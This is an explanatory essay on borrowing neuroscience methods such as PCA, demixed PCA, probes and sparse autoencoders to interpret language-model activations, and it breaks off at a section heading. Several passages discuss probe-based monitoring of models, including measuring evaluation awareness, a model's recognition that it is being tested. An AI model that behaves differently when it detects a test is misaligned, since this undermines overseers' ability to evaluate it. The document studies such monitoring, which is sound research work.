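# Using neuroscience's population analysis methods to interpret language models

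## Recording from a brain and reading a language model's activations

Population analysis is a family of statistical methods for working out what a brain area computes from the joint activity of many neurons. Systems neuroscientists, who study how groups of neurons produce perception, memory and movement, turned to it because single neurons in the higher parts of the cortex are hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs, have much the same difficulty with large language models. A language model computes thousands of numbers for every fragment of text it processes, and few of them have an obvious meaning on their own. Some researchers have therefore borrowed the neuroscientists' methods, partly for safety reasons, because a developer who wants to know whether a model has unintended goals cannot rely only on the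 text it produces. How well the methods transfer depends first on how similar these numbers are to recordings of neurons.

### From spikes to firing rates

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To record them, experimenters place fine electrodes in the tissue, where each electrode picks up voltage fluctuations from all the nearby cells. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, describe the usual processing. Software filters out the slow fluctuations, marks when the voltage crosses a threshold, and groups the resulting waveforms by shape to assign them to separate cells. This grouping, called spike sorting, often needs correction by hand, so the "neurons" in a data set are inferred from the recordings.

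A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per unit of time. Experimenters see only the spikes, so they estimate the rate by counting spikes in short windows or by smoothing the spike train. The count varies between repetitions of the same condition (one combination of experimental settings), so they repeat each condition many times and average over the trials. In the task that Bayones and colleagues use as an illustration, an animal feels two vibrations separated by a two-second delay and reports whether they had the same temporal pattern. Each vibration can have either of two patterns, so there are four conditions.

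The result is an array with three axes: neurons, time and conditions. A hundred neurons recorded over five seconds, in steps of ten milliseconds and under four conditions, give 200,000 numbers. Classical neurophysiology reads this array one neuron at a time, as a set of curves. Population analysis instead takes the activity of every neuron at one moment in one condition, a list of numbers that neuroscientists call the population state. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three neurons fire one, two and zero spikes within a short window. The population state is then the point (1, 2, 0) in a space with one axis per neuron. Over time, the point traces a trajectory.

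### From tokens to activations

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the transformer, the design behind all current large language models, processes text. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation or meaningless fragments. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may at first carry some of the meaning of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible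 next token.

Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They read it, compute something, and add the result back:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention step + output of the feed-forward step

The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes as the transformer's main communication channel. Each coordinate of an activation vector is a unit, the counterpart of a recording channel in the brain. A researcher who saves the residual stream while a model reads a set of prompts gets an array with four axes: units, layers, tokens and prompts. In a model with 4,096 units and 32 layers, a 100-token prompt yields about 13 million numbers. The population state is the vector at one layer and one token, and a type of prompt corresponds to a condition.

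### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Suppose that an animal sees stimulus A or B and then chooses left or right, while experimenters record three neurons with these average rates, in spikes per second:

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, left | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B, right | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds only to the stimulus. Neuron 2 adds ten spikes for stimulus B and ten for a right choice, so it has mixed selectivity, meaning that a single neuron responds to several variables. A rate of 10 from neuron 2 could mean B with left or A with right, and telling these apart requires a second neuron. Neuron 3 also responds to both variables, but their effects don't simply add, because it fires for two of the pairings and not for the others. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity.

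The nonlinear kind allows a linear readout to draw more distinctions. When plotted on neurons 1 and 2 alone, the four population states are the corners of a parallelogram. A straight line can separate A from B, or left from right, but no straight line can separate the pair "A, left" and "B, right" from the other pair, because each pair occupies opposite corners. With neuron 3 as a third axis, the four points no longer lie in one plane, and a flat surface at a rate of 5 on that axis separates the two pairs. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* gives the general rule that the number of distinctions a linear readout can draw grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the population's activity.

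Papers disagree on how much nonlinear mixing the cortex contains. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats nonlinear mixing as the norm and linear mixing as marginal. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* compared two areas that matter for cognitive tasks and found only limited nonlinear mixing in both.

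Superposition is easy to confuse with mixed selectivity, but it describes a whole representation rather than one unit. A representation is in superposition when it holds more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. For example, two units can represent three features if each feature has a direction in the plane 120 degrees from the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative values to zero, as many artificial neurons do, then recovers the feature perfectly. If two features are active together, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features come out at half strength. The scheme therefore works as long as features seldom occur together.

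In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but began storing extra features along overlapping directions when each was rarely active. These were toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues left open how much of the result carries over to real networks.

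A code can have mixed selectivity without superposition. Neurons 1 and 2 in the table carry two variables on two axes, and a change of axes would give each variable its own unit. This distinction affects the choice of method. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard first step in population work, finds perpendicular axes in order of how much the activity varies along them, and it cannot find more axes than there are units. If a language model represents many more features than it has units, PCA may still describe the main directions of variation but cannot list the features.

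### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

AI researchers have borrowed some vocabulary from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a 2023 workshop on artificial intelligence where speakers talked of "probing" networks and of "ablation", neuroscientists' word for making a lesion.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) traces the interest in SAEs to superposition, since an SAE's dictionary can have many more entries than the model has units.

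The remaining tools change the model's activity. Steering adds a vector to the activations to alter behaviour. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to find which replacements change the output.

Tools for reading activations are simple, but their results need to be interpreted with caution. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a network with one neuron for each pairing of a colour and a shape, and no other neurons. A linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up all the red neurons, even though the network has no separate feature for red.

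### Circuits and state spaces

According to Bayones and colleagues, neuroscience moved from studying single neurons to studying populations for two reasons. Recording technology improved until laboratories could follow hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and researchers kept finding neurons with mixed selectivity in higher areas, so a list of what each neuron responds to was a poor summary of what an area does. AI research went through a similar change. Early studies of image networks examined one neuron or filter at a time, inspired by the neuron doctrine, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Researchers then found that single neurons in artificial networks, like many in the brain, respond to several kinds of feature (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

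In 2021 the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer described two rival views of how to explain cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington for his work on reflexes, explains a mental act by specific neurons and the connections between them. Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots and moves its eyes to show which way they drift. In the Sherringtonian explanation, neurons in a visual area respond to motion in their preferred direction and pass the signal to neurons in the parietal cortex, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold and triggers the eye movement. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield for his work on distributed networks, explains the same decision as movement through a space of population states. Its supporters can point out that many of those parietal neurons do not accumulate evidence individually, although the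 accumulation is clear in their combined activity.

Barack and Krakauer side with the state-space view, though they point out that both camps accept that neurons and populations matter and disagree about which comes first in an explanation. Their best case is a memory experiment in which the dimensionality of prefrontal activity was lower on trials where monkeys made errors, a difference that vanished when the analysis left out nonlinear mixed selectivity. No single neuron has a dimensionality of this kind, so the explanation seems to lie at the population level. A defender of circuits can reply that the wiring produces the dimensionality and is therefore the deeper explanation, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

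In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) explicitly applied this contrast to AI. They described mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to understand networks through neurons and circuits, and identified it with the Sherringtonian view. They offered representation engineering as the Hopfieldian counterpart. Their basic procedure is modeled on a brain-imaging study. The researcher writes prompts that vary in a concept such as honesty, collects the model's activations, and fits a linear model to find the direction that tracks the concept. The researcher can then use that direction to monitor or steer the model. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, they raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

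The result supports the method better than it supports the philosophy. Zou and colleagues argued that a purely circuit-based account cannot be right, because some networks keep working after whole layers are removed. But duplicate circuits would have the same effect, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have found independent clusters of components that do exactly the same job. The two camps also overlap in practice, since a direction in activation space can be a node in a circuit. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites the AI company Anthropic's work on learned dictionaries as an example of the move from single neurons to groups, although that work belongs to the circuits tradition.

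### Differences in access

Brains and models differ most in how much of them a researcher can see. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, lists reasons why studying an artificial neural network is easier than studying a brain. Researchers can record every neuron in the network without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and the neurons stay the same between experiments. They also have every connection and its strength, whereas a neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram would still not know how strong each connection was, or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They can switch off any neuron. Researchers in different places can also study the identical network, so they all came to know one numbered unit in a well-known vision model as a car detector.

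A language model gives the same activations each time it runs the same prompt, so there is no noise to remove by averaging over repeated trials. Interpretability researchers instead average over different prompts that share a property, to remove the effects of the prompts' other content. That content does not vary randomly, so averaging can fail to remove it. If the honest prompts in a set are also shorter than the dishonest ones, the difference between the two averages will reflect length as well as honesty.

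Complete access also matters less for population analysis than for studying circuits, where a missing connection may invalidate the account. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that random projections preserve some aspects of a representation's geometry, so even indirect measurements of the brain can reveal them.

A language model is harder to analyze than a brain in two respects, the first of which is time. Neural recordings follow physical time, and a circuit's state at one moment helps cause its state at the next. A single pass through a transformer instead has an order of layers, each with its own weights, and an order of tokens. To study a trajectory, a researcher must choose which order to treat as time.

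The other difficulty is that the units of the residual stream are, in principle, arbitrary. A neuron is a physical cell, so its axis is a natural one to examine. But *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that if an engineer rotated the coordinates of the residual stream and rotated the weight matrices to match, the model would compute exactly the same function, even though every unit would hold a different number. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes them special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. The neurons inside a feed-forward layer have a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not, so mixed selectivity in one of its units may reflect only the choice of axes.

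A few dimensions of a trained language model's residual stream have values far larger than the rest. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes these outliers to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. PCA ranks directions by variance, so its first components may just pick out the outliers.

Even so, rotation seems to account for much of the difference between models that share a design. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a very small language model. An SAE trained on one copy failed on another, with reconstructions worse than a constant guess. After one rotation aligned the two spaces, the SAE explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variance, although the firing patterns of individual dictionary entries matched much less closely. A rotation preserves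 distances and angles, and PCA depends only on those. Methods like PCA therefore suit the residual stream better than a unit-by-unit survey does, if the finding holds in models large enough to be useful.

Neuroscientists devised such methods because they had nothing better. The usual argument for also using them on language models, to which researchers have full access, is that access alone does not provide understanding. Quanta Magazine describes a model's parameters and activations as data "any neuroscientist would envy", but adds that they do not allow anyone to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. Researchers have located a concept in one part of a model and then altered the model's knowledge of it by editing another part. They have also disabled components and found that others took over their function. Keller and Eisenmann argue more generally that engineers understand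 the hardware, the algorithm and the training objective but cannot predict from them what a model will be able to do.

Even a clear view of single units can mislead researchers. According to The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her colleagues found neurons in an image network that fired only for certain objects. When they traced the flow of information, they found that those neurons had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things.

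Olah made his case again in a 2026 keynote to computational neuroscientists. One of them agreed in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) that language models are easier to study than brains. But the same writer answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether neuroscientists could understand a chatbot, and recalled that they had already failed to understand a microprocessor.

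## Demixed PCA and the separation of variables

Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) recovers separate variables from the joint activity of neurons with mixed selectivity. Unlike ordinary PCA, it uses the labels of the experimental conditions and has separate encoding and decoding axes. An encoding axis is the direction along which activity moves when a variable changes, and a decoding axis is the direction onto which a researcher projects activity to read the variable out. This distinction also matters in language models, where the direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for changing the model's behaviour.

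### From PCA to dPCA

PCA starts from a matrix X with one row per unit and one column per moment and condition, after subtracting each row's mean. The aim is to compress the activity into a few numbers and then expand those numbers again with as little error as possible. If the rows of a matrix D are the chosen directions, PCA minimises

‖X − DᵀDX‖²

where the double bars stand for the sum of all squared entries. The product DX is the compressed version, and Dᵀ expands it back to the full set of units. The best directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. As *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) points out, the same axes then serve as both decoder and encoder. The labels of the conditions appear nowhere in the formula, so nothing stops a component from mixing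 several variables.

Kobak, Brendel and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016), using recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. Six possible frequencies for the first vibration and two possible decisions gave 12 conditions. The first six principal components captured 69 percent of the variance in the firing rates, but several of them depended on both stimulus and decision. An older method, which regresses each neuron's rate on stimulus and decision, gave one component for each variable, but the two together captured only 22 percent of the variance.

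dPCA begins by splitting the data into averages, as in an analysis of variance. Take neuron 2 from the table of stimuli and choices above, with rates of 0, 10, 10 and 20. Its overall mean is 10. Its mean is 5 for stimulus A and 15 for stimulus B, so the stimulus part is −5 or +5, and the choice part is the same size. These parts add up to the observed rates exactly, leaving no interaction. Neuron 3, with rates of 0, 10, 10 and 0, has a mean of 5 for either stimulus and either choice. All of its variation is interaction, meaning the part that depends on the particular pairing.

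With time included, the full split is

X = X(common to all conditions) + X(stimulus) + X(decision) + X(interaction) + noise

Each part can change over the course of a trial. The parts are uncorrelated when every condition has the same number of trials, so their variances add up to the total. For each part X_v, dPCA then finds a decoding matrix D_v and a separate encoding matrix F_v that minimise

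‖X_v − F_v D_v X‖²

Demixed PCA takes in all of the activity and tries to reconstruct only the part due to a variable v. Kobak and colleagues show that the reconstruction error is the sum of the variation due to v that the reconstruction leaves out and the variation from other sources that leaks into it. A good decoding axis therefore has to respond to v and ignore the other variables.

Reduced-rank regression finds the solution in three steps. First, an ordinary regression predicts X_v from X, which gives the matrix A = X_v Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. PCA on the predictions AX then finds the few directions that capture most of their variance, and these become the columns of F_v. Finally, the decoder is D_v = F_vᵀA. In practice, researchers penalize large weights to keep the decoder from fitting noise, and they choose the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out trials.

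### Stimulus, decision and time in the cortex

On the vibration data, dPCA captured almost as much variance as PCA and separated the variables far better. Kobak and colleagues measured the separation with an index that equals 1 when all of a component's variance comes from one part of the split. The index averaged 0.55 for individual neurons, 0.76 for the leading principal components and 0.98 for the leading dPCA components. They also analysed three other data sets, one from monkeys remembering locations and two from rats judging odours.

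In all four data sets, 65 to 90 percent of the signal variance was common to all conditions. The neurons' activity mostly rose and fell with the stages of the trial, whatever the stimulus or the decision, so ordinary PCA on such data will mostly capture the timing of the task. Earlier studies had usually left this shared activity out of their figures.

The encoding axes for different variables were mostly close to perpendicular, although dPCA does not require this. Of 277 pairs of axes belonging to different variables, 38 were significantly non-orthogonal. Bayones and colleagues regard near-orthogonality as an organising principle of the cortex because it reduces interference. In motor areas, for example, activity that prepares a movement can occupy different dimensions from activity that produces it, so an animal can plan without moving too early. But random directions in a high-dimensional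 space are also nearly orthogonal. In N dimensions, the cosine between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√N. With 832 neurons, a pair of axes had to exceed a cosine of about 0.11, an angle of roughly 83 degrees, to count as non-orthogonal. In a language model with 4,096 units, the standard deviation is only about 0.016, so finding two nearly perpendicular concept directions is weak evidence that training separated them.

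Kobak and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the neurons' weights and found a single cluster in each data set. The neurons therefore did not form groups specialised for individual components, although the variables were separate in the population as a whole.

The "interaction" components need careful interpretation, because an interaction may be an ordinary variable that the labels left out. In the location task, a monkey saw a square in one place and then a second square in either the same place or the opposite one, and reported whether they matched. Trials were labelled by the location of the first square and by the decision, and the analysis showed strong interactions between the two. But the first location and the answer "match" or "non-match" together determine where the second square was, so the interaction components were really stimulus components, as Kobak and colleagues recognised.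 Similarly, in the odour tasks, the interaction of odour and choice was whether the rat had earned a reward.

### Truth and belief in two units

An invented example shows why dPCA needs two kinds of axis. Suppose a language model's input contains a statement and a remark showing whether the user believes it. The activity of two of the model's units shifts by +(2, 1) if the statement is true and −(2, 1) if it is false. It also shifts by +(1, 2) if the user believes the statement and −(1, 2) if not. The table gives the resulting activity, relative to the average, and its projections onto two directions.

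| Statement | User | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Projection onto (2, 1) | Projection onto (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Believes it | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| True | Disbelieves it | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| False | Believes it | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| False | Disbelieves it | −3 | −3 | −9 | −3 |

PCA finds the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the first accounts for 90 percent of the variance. Neither axis isolates truth or belief, because the first adds them and the second subtracts one from the other.

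A common method in interpretability is to subtract the average activity over false statements from the average over true ones. Here the averages are (−2, −1) and (2, 1), so the difference points along (2, 1). Truth moves the activity in exactly this direction, but the direction is bad for reading truth because belief moves the projection almost as much: a change in truth moves it by 10, and a change in belief moves it by 8. A true statement that the user disbelieves scores 1 and a false one that the user believes scores −1, so a little noise would confuse the two.

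The direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to the belief direction (1, 2), so belief doesn't affect the activity's dot product with it. That dot product is 3 for every true statement and −3 for every false one. For the truth part of the data, dPCA uses reduced-rank regression to find an encoding axis along (2, 1) and a decoding axis along (2, −1), and the reconstruction has no error. If truth and belief had moved the activity in perpendicular directions, the two axes would have coincided.

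Truth moves the activity less along (2, −1) than along (2, 1), so reading along (2, −1) is more sensitive to noise. If each unit also had random noise with a variance of 3, the best decoding axis would be (1, 0), which reads only the first unit. With still more noise, the best axis would approach (2, 1). The best decoding axis therefore depends on everything else that varies in the data, even though the encoding axis for truth stays the same.

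### Directions for reading and directions for steering

In steering, unlike reading, the question is how to change truth without changing belief. Adding twice the encoding axis, (4, 2), does this for the false statement that the user believes. It moves the state from (−1, 1) to (3, 3), which is exactly where the model puts a true statement that the user believes.

Suppose a researcher instead steers along the decoding axis, far enough to raise the truth reading from −3 to 3. This requires adding the vector (2.4, −1.2), which moves the state to (1.4, −0.2). No combination of truth and belief normally produces that state. The matching decoder for belief, (−1, 2), falls from 3 to −1.8, so adding the vector has also changed what the model represents about the user. A researcher who checked only the truth reading might prefer this vector because it is shorter.

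Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models behave this way. They used three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and studied truthfulness and sentiment. For each concept they built a continuous range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two class means, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for the other variation in the data, like (2, −1) in the example, and a very large λ gives the plain mean difference, like (2, 1). For a variable with two values and equally many examples of each, dPCA's decoder with a penalty on large weights belongs to this same range, so the experiment comes close to testing dPCA's two axes on language models.

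They compared the directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. Without that control, a direction might look better at steering just because it disturbed the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was closer to the adjusted end, and the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference.

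The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent better. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts used for probing and steering, that advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third, so much of it seems to have come from the difference in texts. The order of the two optima held more consistently, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

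Their explanation for the gap comes from neuroimaging. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues distinguished a linear classifier's filter, the weights it applies to the data, from the activation pattern, which is how the signal appears in the data. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. In the two-unit example the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and multiplying it by (2, −1) gives (6, 3), which lies along (2, 1). A researcher can therefore estimate a better steering direction from a probe's weights and a good estimate of the covariance.

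Steering can also work when a particular decoding method fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. Some of them changed the model's behaviour even though the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer, could not decode the answer there. A small nonlinear probe recovered the information in five of ten such cases, so failure to decode with one tool is weak evidence that the information is missing.

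### Crossed and confounded prompts

Separating truth from belief depended on having all four combinations. Suppose the prompts contain only users who believe true statements and disbelieve false ones. The activity is then (3, 3) or (−3, −3), the difference of means points along (1, 1), and probes for truth and for belief both score perfectly. A model in which truth moves activity by (2, 1) and belief moves it by (1, 2) fits these data just as well as one in which truth moves it by (3, 3) and belief has no effect. Neither more prompts of the same kind nor a better algorithm would distinguish the two models.

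Such data are confounded. A crossed design, which includes every combination of the variables, avoids this problem, and Kobak and colleagues list it among dPCA's requirements. The alternative is to assume a formula for how the variables combine and use it to estimate the data for missing combinations, but then the result depends on the formula.

Unequal numbers of prompts per cell cause a milder form of the problem. With 100 prompts in each cell where the user is right and 10 in each cell where the user is wrong, the average for true statements is about (2.8, 2.6), and the difference of means points almost along (1, 1) again. Averaging within each cell first, then weighting the cells equally, restores (2, 1). dPCA has a similar rebalancing step because animals do not make every choice equally often.

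Crossing variables is much easier in a language model than in an animal because researchers can write as many prompts as they like, but they cannot dictate the model's answers. In one of the odour experiments, the rats made essentially no mistakes on pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave those odours out for lack of error trials. A study that crosses the truth of a statement with a model's own verdict would likewise lack errors on easy statements. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional two-valued variable, so ten such variables need 1,024 combinations.

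Interactions also remain ambiguous when the variables are crossed. In the example, the interaction of truth and belief is whether the user is right. If a model represented whether the user is right directly, as a third variable, dPCA would still report it as an interaction between truth and belief.

Researchers often look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by taking the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The resulting direction can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, and wrapped identical task text in all 36 pairings. Two directions from the same pairing, built on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while two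 directions from different pairings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then split the variation among the directions much as dPCA splits activity. About 27 percent was common to all the wordings, 40 percent was specific to the wording of the test and 32 percent to the wording of ordinary use. A researcher with only one pair of wordings cannot tell these apart. Across four Qwen models of different sizes, the correlation between size and measured awareness ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of wordings. Four models are few for a correlation, but the correlation also took both signs in two other model families. The models may still represent being tested, and averaging over many wordings may be a way to find that representation.

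### Demixing in language models

Few published studies apply dPCA itself to language-model vectors, and the clearest one is about people. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 participants to tell the story of Cinderella and describe a typical daily routine. They divided the narratives into short utterances and used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each into a vector of 1,536 numbers. They then used dPCA to separate variation due to position in the narrative from variation due to topic.

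The temporal part generalised to new material, distinguishing the beginnings of machine-written stories from their ends with 62.9 percent accuracy. The topic part's accuracy was 53.8 percent, which was not significantly above chance. So dPCA can find a shared variable in embedding vectors like these. But Nour and colleagues used the embeddings to measure human thought, and they analysed only the embedding model's final output, not how its layers produced it.

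The closest work on transformers is *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), which uses regression to split each residual-stream vector into a part due to the task and a part due to the current token. In late layers, the two parts no longer summed to the full vector, which suggested an interaction between task and token. Nearly all of this interaction disappeared when the regression also included the model's output scores for the next token. As with the second square in the monkeys' task, the apparent interaction came from a variable the regression had left out, here the model's upcoming prediction. The evidence is somewhat weaker here, because the output scores are a linear function of the last layer's activity and would account for some of its variance in any case.

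The closer a language model's representations of different variables are to orthogonal, the less demixing they need. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes transformers trained on artificial sequences generated from five hidden factors. The networks learned to represent each factor in its own roughly two-dimensional subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others, even when they had more than enough dimensions to do otherwise. If large models did this for every concept, the mean difference would work for both reading and steering. The gap that Sadeghi and Becker measured for truthfulness suggests that they do not, perhaps because properties of natural text are rarely as independent as factors in an artificial data set.

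The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) draws more directly on neuroscience. It reverses the usual probe by predicting a model's activations from labelled features of the input. The researchers then remove one group of features at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. They use this method partly because the accuracies of ordinary probes are hard to compare. In a speech model, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but these figures do not show which of the two accounts for more of the activity.

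An encoding probe can also handle correlated features, because it measures what each one adds beyond the others. For example, word identity and grammatical category are closely related, but Shen and colleagues found that lexical and syntactic features each made a separate contribution. The method does not need every combination of features, but it assumes that their effects are additive. It also gives no decoding axis, so it does not replace dPCA for monitoring a model.

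### Probes, mean differences and dictionaries

The methods differ mainly in what they need a researcher to label and in how much of the activity they have to account for.

| Method | What the researcher labels | What the method reconstructs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| dPCA | Several variables, in every combination | The part of the activity due to each variable | Variables without labels, and variables whose directions coincide |
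| Probe | One property | The label | How much of the activity the property explains, and whether a correlated property is doing the work |
| Difference of means | One property | The average shift between two groups | Other differences between the groups, which end up in the same direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nothing in advance | The whole activation vector, approximately | Variables that have no dictionary entry of their own |

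The two-unit example also shows how an SAE can miss a variable. A dictionary with separate entries for truth and belief needs two active entries for each prompt, while a dictionary with one entry for each row of the table needs only one. Training rewards sparse use of the dictionary, so it would favour the second. The researcher would then find a feature for "true and believed" and another for "false and believed", but none for truth. However, unlike the labelled methods, SAEs can find a variable nobody thought to look for.

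One weakness of probes is that a flexible enough probe, given enough examples, can learn a task by itself from any representation that preserves the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. For a probe that labels words by part of speech, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

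The check distinguished probes that had similar accuracy on the real task. On an early language model called ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, so part of its accuracy advantage may have come from easier access to each word's identity.

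The design of the control matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words can change their part of speech, as "love" does between noun and verb, whereas the control gives each word a single fixed tag. It argues that the control therefore rewards memorisation and hardly resembles language. Recent work designs the control around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when a researcher patches them in. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average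 of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

When the data are confounded, a probe can have high selectivity even if the model does not represent the target property. For example, with only the two prompt types in which the user is right, a linear probe for truth could have high selectivity while the model represented only the user's belief. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, therefore goes too far for such data when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. Random labels show what a probe could have memorised, but a crossed design is needed to tell which of two correlated properties it has found. Even then, the model may not use the information that the probe reads.

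The difference of means needs a different control, because it involves no trained probe that could memorise the labels. Noël kept the rest of the procedure the same but randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which removes the intended meaning. The resulting directions scored 70 to 116 percent as high as published measurements of evaluation awareness. One reason is that the two classes of test examples differed in format. A classifier that used only which words appeared in a prompt, and no information from the model, separated the classes almost perfectly.

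Ordinary probes have so far done better than SAEs at reading properties that a researcher can already label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and activations from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each SAE probe, a linear classifier, on the dictionary entries that differed most between the two classes. They expected these entries to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

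SAE probes won on some individual tasks, but adding them to a set of standard methods and using validation data to choose the method for each task gave no consistent improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues had also hoped that SAEs would be especially good at exposing flaws in a data set, but found that simpler methods could do much the same. SAEs are appealing partly because their entries seem to correspond to concepts, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with key parts frozen at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on a similar probing test.

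Real models have no list of true features to check a dictionary against. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. It compares methods by F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms. Linear probes trained on the labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The SAEs were trained without labels, so the gap partly measures the value of labels. A probe or dPCA is the better choice for an auditor who suspects a particular property and can write crossed prompts for it, while an SAE is more useful when the auditor has no particular property in mind yet.

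## jPCA and the dispute over rotations in motor cortex

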